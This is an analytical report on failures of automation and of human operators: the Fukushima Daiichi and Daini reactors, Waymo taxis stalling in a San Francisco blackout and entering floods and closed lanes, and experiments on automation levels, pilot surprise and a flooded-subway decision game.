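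Staff relied on the pump for too long. Early on 12 March they began supplying it from the suppression pool, which had no cooling and was certain to heat up. For the next 48 hours nobody measured the pool's temperature or pressure, although connecting batteries would have made this possible. When measurements began on 14 March, the pool was at about 146°C. At the reactor's pressure that day, the procedures called for rapid depressurisation at about 78°C.

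The pump stopped early that afternoon. Staff struggled to open the relief valves, and then found that the fire engine meant to supply Unit 2 had run out of fuel. Water injection began just before 20:00, too late to prevent damage to the core.

The investigations disagree about how much better the staff could have done. The Investigation Committee argued that the staff should have reduced the pressure and injected water while the pump was still running, and noted that a water line was ready by about 5:00 on 14 March. But the National Research Council reports that the seawater in the pit the fire engines used was then going to Unit 3. The explosion at Unit 3 later that morning halted work and caused more damage. Monitoring the pool would have been much simpler than supplying several reactors at once from a single pit.

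### Radiation and physical danger

Damage at Daiichi made further repairs more difficult. Around midnight on 11 March, Unit 1's operators began planning how to release pressure from the containment. The procedures relied on opening the valves from the control room, so the operators had to work out from drawings which valves they could turn by hand. They formed three teams of two. Younger workers volunteered, but their superiors sent older staff because of the danger.

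The first team opened its valve, but radiation forced the others back. Staff eventually used a compressor to open another valve remotely. Venting began at 14:30 on 12 March, when the pressure had reached almost twice the design limit. About an hour later, hydrogen exploded in the reactor building, injuring five people and damaging cables that workers had prepared to restore power to other equipment. The explosion at Unit 3 two days later injured another 11 and destroyed the fire engine and hoses supplying that reactor.

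Radiation limited people even inside the control room, where Unit 1's operators at times wore full face masks and crouched on the Unit 2 side to reduce their exposure. The tsunami had ruined about 5,000 personal radiation meters, and by the night of 12 March TEPCO had found only about 320 that worked. The first shift stayed through the next three shifts, short of food and working toilets. On 15 March, after an explosion at Unit 4, some 650 people left for Daini and about 70 stayed.

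Daini's staff also worked through aftershocks and tsunami warnings, but because their fuel was undamaged, they did not face the radiation and explosions that forced workers at Daiichi to retreat. Even so, according to Masuda, more than 100 people at Daini were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Units 5 and 6

Daiichi's other two reactors survived. Both had been shut down for inspection, so they produced less heat, but Unit 5 was difficult to cool because workers had been testing it at high pressure with its relief valves disabled.

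Unit 6 still had a working air-cooled generator. TEPCO had planned for one unit to supply power to another, and staff connected the generator to Unit 5 by about 5:00 on 12 March. They restored other equipment with the help of cables left in a contractor's warehouse for the inspection work. They also forced open a nitrogen supply line to operate a valve that released pressure from the reactor. Later they installed temporary seawater pumps, and both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

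TEPCO credited cooperation, training and experience, among other things. The National Research Council accepted that preparation had been valuable but gave more weight to improvisation and luck, including the surviving generator and the low heat output of Unit 5.

### Did leadership make the difference?

There is good evidence that Daini's staff were well organised. Masuda sat where he could see the leaders of his teams and regularly told them how he expected the situation to develop. Kawamura and Narabayashi describe experienced operators moving to the control rooms to help the crews and pass information to the emergency centre, where staff recorded the state of each reactor on whiteboards. Masuda and Kawamura worked for TEPCO, so these accounts may emphasise the company's successes.

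The Investigation Committee, in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, criticised Daiichi's response even after allowing for the loss of power and the stress. A TEPCO employee told the committee that testing a replacement pump before switching to it was "the very natural thing to do". The committee interviewed 772 people, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), so its view deserves weight. But its comparison of the two plants covers only Units 2 and 3 at Daiichi, where staff had one to three days to prepare for the loss of their pumps.

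At Unit 1 they had no such opportunity. TEPCO estimates that its fuel was already being damaged at 18:50, more than an hour before Masuda sent the first inspectors into Daini's buildings. His caution was sensible because steam-driven pumps were keeping the fuel in his reactors covered with water, but he would have lost the core if he had waited as long at Unit 1.

The power that remained at Daini also made good leadership easier. Daini's whiteboards were useful because the control rooms had readings and working phones to report them. Daiichi's emergency centre also used whiteboards, but it had lost its automatic displays. Staff there relayed readings from the control rooms by telephone and had much less reliable information to write down.

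Units 5 and 6 survived under Yoshida, who was also in charge of the reactors that melted down, although Unit 5's shift supervisor acted with some independence while the emergency centre was busy elsewhere. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than either Fukushima plant. It stood on higher ground, kept one outside power line and had all three of its reactors in cold shutdown by early the next morning, without a recovery effort like Daini's.

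Surviving power and instruments therefore explain most of the difference between the plants, and probably nearly all of it for Unit 1. Better decisions might have reduced or delayed the damage at Units 2 and 3, but nobody can say whether they would have saved the cores. The Investigation Committee could not determine whether earlier water injection would have prevented the explosions at Units 1 and 3. At Daini, the remaining power alone did not restore cooling. Without the staff's repairs, the suppression pools at three of the four units would have kept heating, and those reactors would probably have been in serious danger within days.

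### What fully automatic systems could have done

At Daini, automation could have handled much of the first night. The steam-driven pumps would probably have started automatically when the water level fell, as the emergency pump did at Daiichi Unit 3. Software could also have reduced the pressure in steps, tested the make-up pumps and switched to them, if designers had planned for it and put motors on every necessary valve. It might have acted more consistently than operators working from contradictory procedures. But it could not have cleared debris, tested wet motors or laid cable, and without this work most of the heat could not be carried to the sea.

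More software would have done little for Daiichi Units 1 and 2, because it would have lost power along with the instruments and controls. At Unit 3, software could have prevented the operators from stopping the emergency pump until another source of water was working. That might have kept water flowing longer, but it would also have kept them from shutting down a pump they thought was about to break.

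Unit 1 needed cooling that could continue without electricity. The isolation condenser nearly provided this, but its valves closed when the power failed. If the valves inside the containment had stayed open, workers might have been able to restart the condenser by opening the outer valves by hand, provided they realised in time that it had stopped. They would eventually have had to refill its tank too.

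Leaving the valves open is also risky, because steam could escape if a pipe broke during a power failure. Like the Maeslant barrier, which can cause flooding whether it stays open or closed, the condenser's valves had no position that was safe in every emergency. Better-protected batteries would have reduced the problem by keeping power on for the logic that checks for a real leak. Regulators have since required portable pumps and generators, which people still have to connect.

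## Driverless taxis in a blackout and a flood, 2025 and 2026

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Unlike the automation at Fukushima Daiichi, which lost its power and instruments, the driverless taxis on the streets kept their own power and sensors. But many of them stopped, some in the path of emergency vehicles. Their software was waiting for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to continue, and the workers could not keep up with the requests.

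The taxis belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. AI software drives them with nobody at the wheel. They operate in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In ordinary traffic they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in 2026 some drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

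### Dark signals and remote confirmation

In a filing to California's utilities commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, Waymo (2026) said its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. In some cases, such as a blackout, the software also asks a remote assistance worker to confirm that the car can safely proceed, and the car waits in place until somebody answers.

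On an ordinary day the answer usually comes quickly, so the check causes only a short delay. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, describes the check as a precaution from the early days of the service. It had worked well in smaller outages.

The arrangement treats stopping as fail-safe, but stopping in the middle of a junction is often unsafe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system may not deserve to be classed as able to operate without a person if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

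### The evening of 20 December

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark; by Waymo's account, its cars cross them without notable trouble |
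| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
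| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for a burning building; a Waymo car blocks one of them, and a dispatcher is still on hold with the company at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The cars probably had to cross some of the same dark junctions to reach a parking place or a depot.

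California counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 of these stops in the affected area, where 829 of its cars operated for at least part of that time. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 64 stops. According to Waymo, some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and only a review of each one could establish whether the car needed help.

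The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the 2 hours and 36 minutes on hold; one call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted the company himself. The city believes its counts are too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

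The two sets of figures are compatible but measure different things. Waymo's 96% includes every stop that ended with the car driving away, however long it lasted and whether the car was on a quiet street or in front of an ambulance. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

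The authority's summary of the hearing describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, and press accounts have made the same mistake. The 1,593 figure counts stops, and only 829 cars were in the area, an average of just under two stops per car. Nobody outside the company knows how many different cars stopped.

Waymo also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, about 23% of the crossings would have involved a long stop (1,593 ÷ 7,000). The true share is lower because some stops had other causes, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

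The blackout would have caused serious congestion even without driverless cars. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not concern driverless cars. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled taxis from those of the blackout. The 40-minute ambulance incident and the obstruction of fire crews are firmer evidence of the taxis' effects, because dispatchers recorded which vehicle was in the way.

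### How the queue grew

Waymo has also declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 workers answer two requests a minute each, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 20 requests a minute, and a car seldom has to wait. In a blackout it sends 50, and the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After eight minutes, 80 cars are waiting, and the next car to join them will wait two minutes, long enough for California to count a stoppage. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait

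300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes.

In this example, demand exceeds the workers' capacity by only a quarter. Adding five workers or cutting requests by a fifth would stop the queue from growing. Such an overload is hard to anticipate because the service works well until demand passes the limit, then gets steadily worse.

In a real queue, the backlog would level off once much of the fleet had stopped, because a waiting car cannot send a second request. But stalled cars hold up traffic, which creates new problems for the cars behind them. Smith noticed some taxis blocking each other in pictures from that evening. Answering requests in the order they arrive is inefficient when a car with permission to go cannot move until the one in front does. He suspects that companies in the industry lack good systems for deciding which requests to answer first, and that this can lengthen delays well beyond what a shortage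 of staff would cause.

A conventional fleet of 800 taxis has 800 drivers, and in a blackout each of them deals with one junction at a time. Waymo's cars share a pool of people that was large enough for ordinary days, so a single blackout can overload the backup for every car at once, which is a common-cause failure of the human part of the system. The hotline for emergency services failed in the same way, and Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its answers on the hotline too. The company had some warning of this on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and it dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

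Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. In the invented example, this second change would help more than hiring a few extra workers because it reduces the number of requests. But it also removes a human check during a blackout, when traffic is least predictable. Whether that is safe depends on how often workers used to stop a car from making a mistake, and Waymo has not published that number either.

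These changes would not be enough if the cars lost contact with the workers altogether. The requests evidently got through on 20 December, but Smith points out that an outage that disabled the mobile networks would leave the cars without remote help. The city is most concerned about a major earthquake, which could start fires and block roads while driverless cars were stopped on routes that fire engines and evacuees needed.

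### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove in. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

The sensors had worked, so the error lay in how the software responded to their warning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. One plausible cause is that the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road when the water might have been shallow.

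The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could drive without a human driver, but it did not take them off the road. In American law a recall is a commitment to correct a safety defect, and Waymo, which owns all the cars, could change how they operated without bringing them to a workshop. It had introduced an interim remedy on the day of the accident, using weather data and altered maps to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It told the regulator it was still developing the final remedy.

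The interim remedy failed its first serious test a month later. On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding began before the official flash flood advisory. A restriction based on forecasts could not help with a flood that arrived before its forecast, and the cars' own response to water still needed fixing. An AJC videographer's Waymo got stuck three times that day, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

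Waymo responded by stopping service wherever storms threatened. By 25 May it had suspended operations in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It resumed service for San Antonio customers in September, after its cars had driven there without passengers for a few weeks. By then Waymo had sped up its weather alerts and updated the software to better detect floodwater and steer around it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). CultureMap does not identify these changes as the final remedy that Waymo had promised the regulator.

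Heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November tested the new arrangements. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). On Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, a Waymo car stopped in front of the flood. This was a better response than the one in San Antonio, but the car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). A human driver would probably have followed the others through. Another Waymo broke down elsewhere in the city. Five days later the company suspended the service again because of rain and unusually high tides (KPRC AM 950, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

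For floods, Waymo still relies heavily on people to watch the weather and decide whether to withdraw the cars. People are much better suited to this than to answering 50 requests a minute, because a forecast storm gives them hours to decide and one decision covers the whole fleet. However, this approach does not protect against unforecast floods.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road closures also matters in disasters, because police and road crews rely on cones, signs and hand signals to keep drivers away from danger. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, five on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or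 prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The problem returned, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo installed another update to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Within days, three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

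California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will stay in force until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

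On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed lanes, and Waymo had not finished a remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had already corrected that fault by 6 November. Police also directed traffic by hand during the San Francisco blackout, so coping with a blackout includes following an officer's signals.

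### Identical behaviour across a fleet

Whatever misleads one driverless car is likely to mislead others with the same software, so seven of them may well steer between the same cones on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. An average failure rate hides this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 human taxi drivers each have a 1% chance of blocking a road during a blackout, so that a typical blackout produces about eight blocked roads. Now suppose that 800 identical cars cause no trouble in 99 blackouts and all stop in the hundredth. The average is still eight per blackout, but the city would have 800 cars to tow in one evening, far more than it could handle if it were equipped to tow eight.

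Identical software is also an advantage, because Waymo can correct the whole fleet at once. It restricted every car within hours of the San Antonio accident, and the first construction-zone update reached them all in 13 days. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that fast. But only some of Waymo's updates have fixed the faults they were meant to fix.

| Problem | What Waymo changed | What happened afterwards |
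|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | New software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 | Most of the reported incidents came later |
| Driving into floodwater | Restrictions from 20 April 2026; better detection by September | A car got stuck in Atlanta in May; one stopped at the water's edge in San Francisco in November |
| Entering freeway construction zones | New software on all driverless cars by 29 June 2026 | At least eight more incidents in October and early November |
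| Entering closed freeway lanes | A further update on 6 November 2026 | Three cars entered a closure within days |

School-bus violations may have become less frequent after the software fix. NHTSA is investigating 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* dates the faulty software from late August to early November 2025, less than three months, and the fix had been in place for almost a year when the investigation opened. Even a much lower rate of violations could have produced more of them in that time, especially in a growing fleet. This explanation fits the closed-lane incidents less well, because they resumed within months of one update and within days of another.

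### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety record in ordinary traffic is very good. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Human drivers also block junctions, ignore road signs and drive into floods, sometimes fatally. The car that San Antonio's flood swept away was empty, but a human-driven car would have had at least the driver in it.

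However, the average is a poor measure of performance in disasters, because almost none of those miles were driven in one. Assuming each of the 829 cars in San Francisco drove 50 miles during the blackout, those miles would make up about 0.015% of the total. Waymo could do badly in every disaster without noticeably changing its crash rate. The injury crash rate also excludes the harm the city complained of, because a car can delay an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing. When Waymo withdraws its cars before a storm, its statistics exclude the storm, while those for human drivers still include the people who stay on the road. Withdrawing the cars may still be the right decision, though it leaves passengers to find another way home.

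A fair comparison of driverless and human-driven cars would cover the same streets during the same hours. For a blackout, researchers would need to know how often each kind of car crashed or blocked a dark junction, and how long the blockages lasted. Traffic cameras could supply some of the data on human drivers. Waymo has the data on its driverless cars but claims confidentiality for its detailed stoppage records, so the city cannot see how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station. Waymo reasonably objects that each stop needs expert review, but its experts and the city's could review a random sample together.

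Human drivers and driverless cars are harder to compare in floods, because the useful measure is the share of drivers who drive into the water when they reach a flooded road. Waymo's sensors can record every flood its cars encounter. The human rate is unknown, because rescue services count the people who needed rescuing but not those who turned back. Roadside cameras at places that flood often would be the simplest way to estimate it.

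The remote assistance system is easier to test because the test doesn't require a disaster. San Francisco has asked for joint exercises with the companies, including some on the road. On a closed course with the traffic lights off, Waymo could withhold remote assistance from a group of cars, then measure how many get through the junction without it and how long the rest block the way.

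## Experiments on operators, automation and AI agents when something fails

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the failure, repeat it and record every result, as they could by running driverless cars on a closed course with the traffic lights off. Accident reports lack this control because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. Experiments on operators have had mixed results. In laboratory tasks, mostly with students, more automation improved routine work but left people less able to take over when it failed. Licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator showed no such trade-off, although they faced a different kind of failure.

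### What accident reports leave out

Suppose a plant has 10,000 disturbances over many years. Automatic control corrects 9,900 of them, mostly without anyone noticing. Operators correct 90 of the other 100, and the last ten become accidents. Investigators write a report on each accident, and the operators fail in all ten. Someone who reads only those reports cannot tell that operators succeeded 90% of the time, or that the automation succeeded 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but real accident records also leave out the successes.

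Accident reports are subject to selection bias because they include only disturbances that ended in accidents. They show what share of accidents involved operators, but a designer needs to know how often disturbances involving operators end in accidents. Calculating that rate also requires a count of the disturbances that ended well, which few organisations keep.

Even a complete record would not make the comparison fair. In the example, operators fail 10% of the time and the automation 1%, but the operators received only the disturbances that the automation had already failed to handle. To compare the two fairly, an experimenter has to give both the same problems.

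Near misses often go unrecorded too. AmerenUE did not tell its regulator about the September overflow at Taum Sauk until after the reservoir collapsed. The first Lion Air crew landed safely, but the defect entry was incomplete, and another crew took off with the same fault.

Statistics that come only from accidents have the same weakness. In 58% of 26 documented aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, the crew had lost track of the situation and was slow to notice or respond to it. This is good evidence that experienced pilots have the problem, but it does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous, because the list omits every flight on which the automation worked or the pilots caught the fault in time.

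### Counting the faults that crews correct

NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook tried to count the successes in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Airliners made about 244 million flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. The researchers used the common estimate that human error contributes to 80% of accidents, which gives about 310. They also used a finding from observers in cockpits that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights, or 48.8 million flights in this period. For every accident involving human error, crews therefore handled malfunctions on about

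48,800,000 ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000 flights.

This figure is not the number of accidents that crews prevented, because many malfunctions are minor and the aircraft would often land safely even if nobody responded. The calculation also assumes that the observed flights are representative of airlines worldwide and that "human error" means the same thing in every accident report.

The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of those flights would have crashed without the crew's response, crews prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. If the share was one in 10,000, they prevented about 4,900 accidents, or 16 for each one that involved human error. The true share is unknown, but it would have to be extremely small for crews on today's aircraft to do more harm than good.

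However, manufacturers build current aircraft assuming a crew is aboard. An aircraft designed to fly without pilots would handle some of these malfunctions automatically, so the estimate does not measure how many accidents such an aircraft would have.

### The trade-off in laboratory experiments

Experiments usually compare several degrees of automation. At the lowest, the automation gathers information for the operator. At higher degrees, it also interprets the information, then chooses an action, and finally carries it out. In a typical experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*) had thirty people perform a control task with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people coped without it.

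In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. They call the pattern they found the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers could not average the scores directly. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1, if the measure fell consistently as the degree of automation increased, to +1, if it rose consistently.

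| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the trade-off, but they show only its direction and consistency. A designer cannot use a correlation of −0.34 to calculate how much worse people would perform or how many takeovers would fail. In five of the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown, performance was worse with more automation, while the other four showed little effect or the opposite.

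The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions if they might need to take over. This is plausible, because choosing actions requires people to keep thinking about the system. But the −0.90 is based on very little evidence, because only two of the six experiments tested people after a complete breakdown.

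The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* examined the other four and found little support for the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel doing an unfamiliar task, and made no significant difference in the other two experiments. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested a takeover after a breakdown, and it also found no significant effect.

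### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which helped them carry out a sequence of steps. Each crew used it at four degrees of automation, from fully manual to highly automated.

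The fault resembled the one at Three Mile Island. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small valves that control the main relief valves. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not move to its next step. The crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the leak. A second problem then disturbed the plant, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events activated the relief system again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced it again.

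More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded, or how heavy they found the workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would get worse. When the researchers later added data from two more scenarios in the same series, they again found no significant effect on response time or performance.

The operators felt less involved when the automation did more. They may have sensed a real danger that did not affect their performance in these scenarios, or disliked an unfamiliar system.

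### Why the results may differ

Wickens and colleagues argue that the nuclear experiment did not properly test their theory, because the valve failed rather than the automation. The theory concerns people who lose the automation's help or receive bad advice from it. In the simulator, the procedure system worked correctly and stopped when a step could not be completed. It may have helped the crews by drawing their attention to the fault.

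This objection is the most important one for plants with failed sensors. At Taum Sauk and on the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation kept acting on false readings, which is a harder situation than a procedure that stops. The nuclear experiment gives some evidence that experts can still notice a broken valve when a procedure is automated, but no such evidence for automation that keeps acting on false readings.

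The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of plant measurements, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Because the ratings came after the scenario, the crews might already have worked out what had happened. Asking earlier would have meant interrupting them, which could have changed how they worked.

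With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Suppose a crew misses a fault 10% of the time when working manually and 30% of the time with high automation. If eight crews work each way, the automated condition has about a 24% chance of showing no more misses than the manual one. The real experiment was more sensitive than this, because it measured response times and tested every crew in all four conditions. The extra scenarios also make a large effect less likely, but a small one could still matter in a plant where a single failure is catastrophic.

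Expertise may explain part of the difference. When the automation stops, a licensed operator can draw on years of training and two colleagues, while a student has only an hour of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one should not guide the design of the other. They also doubt that designers can rank real automation on a single scale. Several airlines adopted fixed levels of automation but later dropped them because pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in many ways.

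Their view goes too far if it leads designers to ignore the laboratory results. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested experts in a complex simulation, and their results supported some of the laboratory findings. The evidence suggests that the trade-off is real in some conditions, but that nobody can yet predict its size in a particular control room.

Displays that show operators what the automation is doing might reduce the trade-off. In experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), these displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures, so the displays need testing with each kind of automation. They also need testing with false sensor readings, because showing what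 the automation is doing will not reveal that its information is wrong.

The experiments may also have differed in how much they surprised the operators. Every scenario in the nuclear study involved a stuck relief valve, so after the first one the crews had some reason to expect another. Operators in a real emergency would not have had such recent practice. Even with it, some crews did not find the solution, and some that did were slow to use it.

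### Pilots facing expected and unexpected failures

Airlines have to test their pilots regularly on certain emergencies, and the pilots usually know what is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied whether this training works when the emergency is unexpected. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave each of them abnormal events from their regular training, both in the familiar form and in less predictable circumstances.

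The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events came in the familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. They knew the correct actions, so their difficulty was in recognising the situation and deciding which actions it called for. Routine training gave them little practice at this because they already knew from the schedule which event was coming.

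In a second experiment, twenty airline pilots recovered from two stalls in a moving simulator, one they expected and one they did not. PsyPost reports that surprise made them less likely to follow the recovery procedure, and quotes the researcher Annemarie Landman describing skills from predictable training as "brittle". Air France 447's copilots had a harder task because they were surprised at night, with conflicting instruments and no recent practice.

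Training can reduce the problem. In another simulator experiment, pilots who had practised unpredictable and varied scenarios handled an unexpected situation better than pilots with conventional training. The two groups did about equally well on the control tests, so an airline that tested only familiar emergencies would not have seen the difference.

These results also affect estimates of human error probability. Operators who expect trouble in a simulator session will probably look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary shift. The experiments give reason to distrust reliability figures from tests that the operators could predict, but they do not provide a general correction factor, because the effect of surprise depends on the task and the time available.

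### A flooded subway with a missing sensor

In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026), Lou, Liang and colleagues tested how people learn to make decisions during a flood when an important sensor is missing. The 51 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and an online marketplace for small jobs, played subway dispatchers in a computer game. They did not have to be professional dispatchers.

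The game showed the water level at two stations but not on the track between them. In each round, players had 20 seconds to estimate the hidden level and decide whether to let a train through. They lost 10 points for stopping a train and 50 for trapping one in floodwater. If players earned nothing for a safe passage, they should have let the train through whenever the chance of flooding was below 20%, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. Any reward for a safe passage would raise that threshold.

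The game revealed the true water level after each decision. Everyone played ten episodes of up to ten rounds, and an episode ended early if a train was trapped.

The researchers gave the same situations to a learning model that imitates how people learn from memory. The model stores each situation with the choice it made and the result. In a new situation, it retrieves similar ones, gives more weight to recent and frequent experiences, and picks the action with the better average result. It started with about 50 examples from severe floods, so at first it was more cautious than the people.

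The players' estimates improved until the sixth episode, when they were about as accurate as the model's. The seventh episode went badly.

| Episode | Average error in people's estimates | Average overestimate of the water | Players who trapped a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.6% | 11.6% | 30 or 33 of 51 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 16.0% | 44 or 46 of 51 |
| 10 | 23.2% | 10.7% | 22 or 24 of 51 |

The paper gives two slightly different counts of trapped trains, but both peak in the seventh episode. People's average error was 3.9 percentage points higher than the model's in that episode and 4.4 points higher in the eighth. People and the model had agreed on up to 63% of decisions, but this share fell to 47% in the eighth episode before recovering to 59% by the end.

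Lou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle. People became skilled, grew overconfident and took more risks until many of them trapped trains. They then overreacted, expecting too much water and stopping trains that could have passed safely. The model did not overreact, because each disaster was one more experience added to its memory.

The timing supports only part of this explanation. An episode ended as soon as a train was trapped, so players made all their seventh-episode estimates before that episode's disaster. That disaster therefore cannot explain their larger overestimates, although trains trapped earlier may. The eighth episode is better evidence of overcorrection, because most players had just trapped a train.

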